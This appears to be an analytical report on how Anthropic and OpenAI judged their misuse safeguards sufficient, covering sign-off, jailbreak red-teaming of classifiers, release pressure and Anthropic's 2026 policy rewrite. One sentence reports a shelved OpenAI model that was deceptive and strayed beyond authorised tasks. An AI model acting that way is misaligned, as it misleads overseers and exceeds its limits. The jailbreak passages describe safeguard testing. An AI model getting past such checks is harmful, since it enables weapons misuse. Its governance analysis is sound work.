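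Anthropic received far more criticism than OpenAI over the security of its model weights, largely because it had published more. It had named the attackers it intended to stop and logged the change to that list, so critics could judge it against its own stated standard. If OpenAI had decided in the same month that its own engineers were too hard to defend against, nobody outside the company would have known.

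## Who judged the safeguards sufficient, and under what pressure

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the same executives judged whether the classifiers, monitors, repair procedures and security controls were together good enough and decided whether to release the model.

### Sign-off at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each of its two ASL-3 standards, arguing that it had met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final judgment. They had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either's approval.

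The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposed changes to the policy, oversaw its implementation and made judgment calls about what it meant. Karnofsky, who worked on the report about the deployment safeguards, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was an adviser reporting to this officer. The officer was therefore judging a case that the officer's own staff had helped to write. This is understandable, because the people who understand a safeguard best are usually close to the work, but under the policy, nobody had the job of arguing against a release. The policy did provide for roughly yearly outside reviews, which would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

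The Trust may also have been a weaker check than Anthropic had planned. It was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, according to a TIME report cited in Garrison Lovely's Obsolete article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal Safeguards Report, a type of document that OpenAI acknowledges is similar to Anthropic's. The group found the safeguards sufficient, but the chief executive or his designee had the final say. The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends.

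| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for misuse | "Robust to persistent attempts" | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Advice | Feedback from internal teams, outside experts optional | Safety Advisory Group, outside experts optional |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates |
| Board | Informed before release | Can review and reverse the decision |
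| Published account | Redacted Safeguards Report | Summary of the Safeguards Report in the system card |

Outsiders could check only part of either case. Anthropic kept internal the details of its threat models and its documentation of how the safeguards would work on partners' systems, so there was almost no public evidence for two of the seven criteria in the Deployment Standard. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the threat model details, since they could help someone build a weapon. It withheld the partner documentation for confidentiality.

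Anthropic also promised in the report to keep an inventory of its deployed models and to assess whether its classifiers still protected them on every "surface", meaning every product or route through which people use a model. An inventory that included the contractors' platforms would have exposed the eleven-month gap there. Publishing the promise gave outsiders no way to check whether Anthropic had kept it.

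OpenAI's outside testers saw more than the public did. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had the text of OpenAI's internal policy. But under its framework, OpenAI seeks outside testing of its safeguards only if it thinks the release warrants it, and the testers have no vote on whether the safeguards are sufficient. They reported flaws, and OpenAI decided which ones mattered and when it had fixed enough of them.

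### What "robust" and "sufficiently minimize" came to mean

OpenAI ended its case for ChatGPT agent with a list of remaining risks and a reason for accepting each. One risk was that its rules might let some harmful content through, because experts disagree about where dangerous biology begins. OpenAI accepted this risk because it thought the rules were more likely to block too much than too little. It did not set a figure for how high any of the risks would have to be for it to hold the model back.

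OpenAI's High capability threshold concerns help for novices, but outside specialists warned that the model might also help experts create and use known biological agents. OpenAI says it addressed that danger before the launch too, although the threshold did not require it. The threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI had promised in its framework to build safeguards against both. Its argument is incomplete, however, because the two monitors screen for biological content and the card contains no separate argument that the protection against chemical weapons was sufficient.

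Anthropic had made a similar choice about chemistry, but it explained how it read its own standard. It interpreted "robust" as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, called this interpretation "largely qualitative", and gave several reasons for it.

The first was that nobody could calculate a better target. No one had established that AI would help people build such weapons, so there were no real-world statistics for working out how much a safeguard reduced the danger. Anthropic also said it believed it had achieved its original aim. When it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, and it said it had set out to end that situation.

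Anthropic considered two stricter readings of the policy. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other would have required safeguards that worked every time against the threats it had identified. It rejected both because the policy did not clearly require them and allowed for some attacks to succeed. It also cited the policy's principle that precautions should be proportional, and argued that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh the benefits.

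Anthropic's own red-teaming criterion offered a more moderate reading than those two extremes. It required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. A safeguard can be a significant obstacle and still not meet that criterion. Skilled people had broken the February classifiers in about 50 hours. The need for that much work would stop most curious users, but not necessarily a determined group with months to spend. In an appendix, Anthropic matched the criterion to its test results but did not explain why those results showed that attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed.

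The historical argument is more persuasive because outsiders can check it. Jailbreaks used to be something anyone could look up, but new ones came to take experts many hours, and Anthropic later went nine months without learning of a public universal jailbreak. But this argument compares the safeguards with earlier protection rather than with the protection the threat requires.

In a long comment under Karnofsky's post, a critic says they believe people can break practically any model with about 10 hours of work, which "maybe satisfies" the ASL-3 commitment but is a tiny fraction of the time needed to make a biological weapon. The critic admits to having thought about jailbreaks for only about five hours, and the estimate is well below the times Anthropic and its researchers published. Even 50 hours, though, would be a small part of such a project. But the critic doesn't account for skill.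 The people who broke the classifiers were unusually good at it, while Anthropic's threshold concerns people with only a basic technical background, most of whom would have to wait for someone else's jailbreak.

Anthropic published its interpretation on the day it released the model. The policy allowed the company to settle ambiguities this way, but outsiders who had expected a stricter reading had no chance to object before the release.

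### Evidence that the deadline produced work

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea behind these policies. One aim was to make companies build protections urgently. If a company has publicly said that a model with a certain ability isn't safe without a particular safeguard, it will be embarrassed to reach that ability without that safeguard.

Karnofsky believes this worked for jailbreaks. He writes that Anthropic's models would not be as resistant to them without something very like the policy, and that researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because of it.

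After the classifiers were invented, engineers still had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep the classifiers' cost down, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other work and their own opinions about what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, they all knew from the policy that the company wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate it. He thinks that otherwise only some teams would have cared, and the protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

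Writing the Safeguards Report also helped. Karnofsky says that gathering the evidence in one place showed the company where its biggest weaknesses were. Later, when colleagues discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, they often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next update to the report.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its own February 2026 assessment. It wrote that the policy had led it to develop more accurate classifiers and that ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and noted that some companies had since built classifiers for biological weapons.

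Both accounts come from inside Anthropic, and both appeared on the day it replaced the policy. The new policy relies on public goals to create the same kind of pressure, so its defenders had a reason to report that the pressure had worked. We can't check what would have happened in 2024 without the old policy, but the dates are consistent with their claim. Anthropic was recruiting people to attack its classifiers in August 2024, long before any model needed them, and two months later it published plans for ASL-3 built around those classifiers.

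Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects deserved so much effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. In listing the coordination tasks, he mentions customers and partners but not the contractors who help train the models, whose conversations had no protection during this work.

He adds that most of the pressure came from leadership's public commitment to the goal, not from the threat of a delay, because staff knew that anyone who got in the way would meet resistance. If he is right, a company could drop the threat and keep most of the benefit. But he was defending a policy that did this, and the 2025 experience can't show whether he is right because staff faced both kinds of pressure at once.

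### Pressure to release

In April 2025, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete. This is evidence that OpenAI was hurrying in general, but not that it rushed the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which UK government testers had been attacking since May. Also in April, OpenAI wrote in its new framework that it was releasing better models "more often than ever" and needed testing methods that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests on every covered model and reserve slower investigations, such as laboratory studies, for cases where it wanted more evidence.

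Both companies' rules address competition through clauses that let them lower their requirements in response to a less careful rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. Neither company relied on its clause for these releases, since both said their safeguards met the full standard. However, OpenAI's framework could produce a similar result less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must announce if it lowers its requirements under the clause, but not how much weight the group gave to rivals' models in an ordinary review.

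Anthropic dropped one of its promises during the warning period. In its first policy, in September 2023, it had promised to define ASL-4, the next level of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Claude Opus 4 was released, Lovely reported that Anthropic had released it under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated. After he published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model was getting close to those abilities, and that the current policy did not include them.

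The word "quietly" in the headline is only partly fair. Anthropic had recorded the decision in its policy's change log on 31 March, 35 days after its warning. It said the old promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the summary on its web page did not mention dropping the promise, so readers had to open the policy or a marked-up comparison to find out.

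The change removed a task that Anthropic would otherwise have had to finish before releasing Claude Opus 4. It did not reduce the model's protections, because the promise concerned the level above. Six weeks later, the company narrowed its Security Standard, the second time it had loosened its commitments between the warning and the launch. There is no public evidence that the release date was the reason for either change.

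Karnofsky gives the frankest description of the pressure. He writes of an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He was describing the thresholds after ASL-3, which concern help for state weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. People understood the policy to require protection against state hackers at that point, which Anthropic had no realistic way to build in time. Admitting that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky says he felt the pressure but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

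His account also helps explain why Anthropic could be cautious in May 2025. By then it had classifiers that refused few harmless requests, so it could treat Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and still launch it, although the classifiers used some computing power and annoyed some biologists. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, with its monitors already running on o3. A precautionary designation is much easier to make when the safeguards are nearly finished, so these two decisions are little evidence of what either company would have done if the safeguards had been months away.

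### Whether any release waited

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it held back its model until a safeguard was ready, and neither has Google about Gemini 2.5 or xAI about Grok 4. The safeguards may have been finished on time, as the frameworks were meant to ensure. A company may have delayed a model without saying so, since companies rarely publish the launch dates they miss. Or it may have interpreted its standard in a way that let it keep to its schedule.

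Both release schedules appear to have left little spare time in the final weeks. Anthropic's last bug bounty ended four days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Four days was enough time to retrain a classifier against a newly discovered attack, but not to redesign the system if the bounty had exposed a basic flaw. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent before the UK AI Security Institute had tested the updated safeguards. OpenAI's framework did not require that test, but a company determined to wait for the best available evidence would have waited for it.

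Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company will pause or significantly slow its work on its own because of such a policy. He thinks a pause by one company could be a good idea in some future circumstances, but that it would be unwise to commit to one in advance. OpenAI did shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. The reported problems were that the model was deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, not that safeguards against misuse were missing.

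### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Under the old version, it had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But it turned most of the stronger requirements for later models into recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them alone.

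Anthropic now relies on two kinds of document for much of what the required safeguards used to do. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic can change its goals and grades its own progress toward them. The other is the risk report, due every three to six months, in which the company describes its models' abilities and safeguards and estimates the remaining danger. Anthropic regards its 2025 Safeguards Report as a prototype for risk reports. In the 2025 report, Anthropic had to argue that it met a standard, but a risk report only requires it to describe the risk, however high.

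Anthropic's first reason for the change was the uncertainty that had led to the precautionary designation. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but "we can't rule it out" proved a weak argument for action. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the company could not meet the requirements for the next levels by itself. It could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

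Karnofsky argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He also expects risk reports to be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion no longer obliges the company to stop. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, the month of Anthropic's warning, so he already wanted a different kind of policy while he was helping the company meet its old standard.

Two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds about most of it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it wouldn't, it could either invoke the clause about rivals, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added, or drop the commitment openly, which they preferred. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they think Anthropic could have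 promised more without giving up much, such as board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects that models no longer have to pass any gate before release. The recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He asks whether readers who trust Anthropic with that decision would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He concedes that giving governments the decision would also be dangerous, because they could use a veto over releases as leverage, and he doesn't offer a solution.

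The critic who commented on Karnofsky's post regards the change as a broken promise. Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though the policy had always allowed for revision.

The old policy was a weaker check than Mowshowitz's objection implies, because in 2025 Anthropic's executives also judged their own argument, against a standard whose meaning they had settled themselves. But he is right that something has been lost. Under the old policy, the company publicly claimed that it had met a named standard before a release, and critics could try to show that the claim was false, which is harder to do with an estimate that the risk is "low".

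If Anthropic's executives decide to go ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the risk report, which gives executives less freedom than they had in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.
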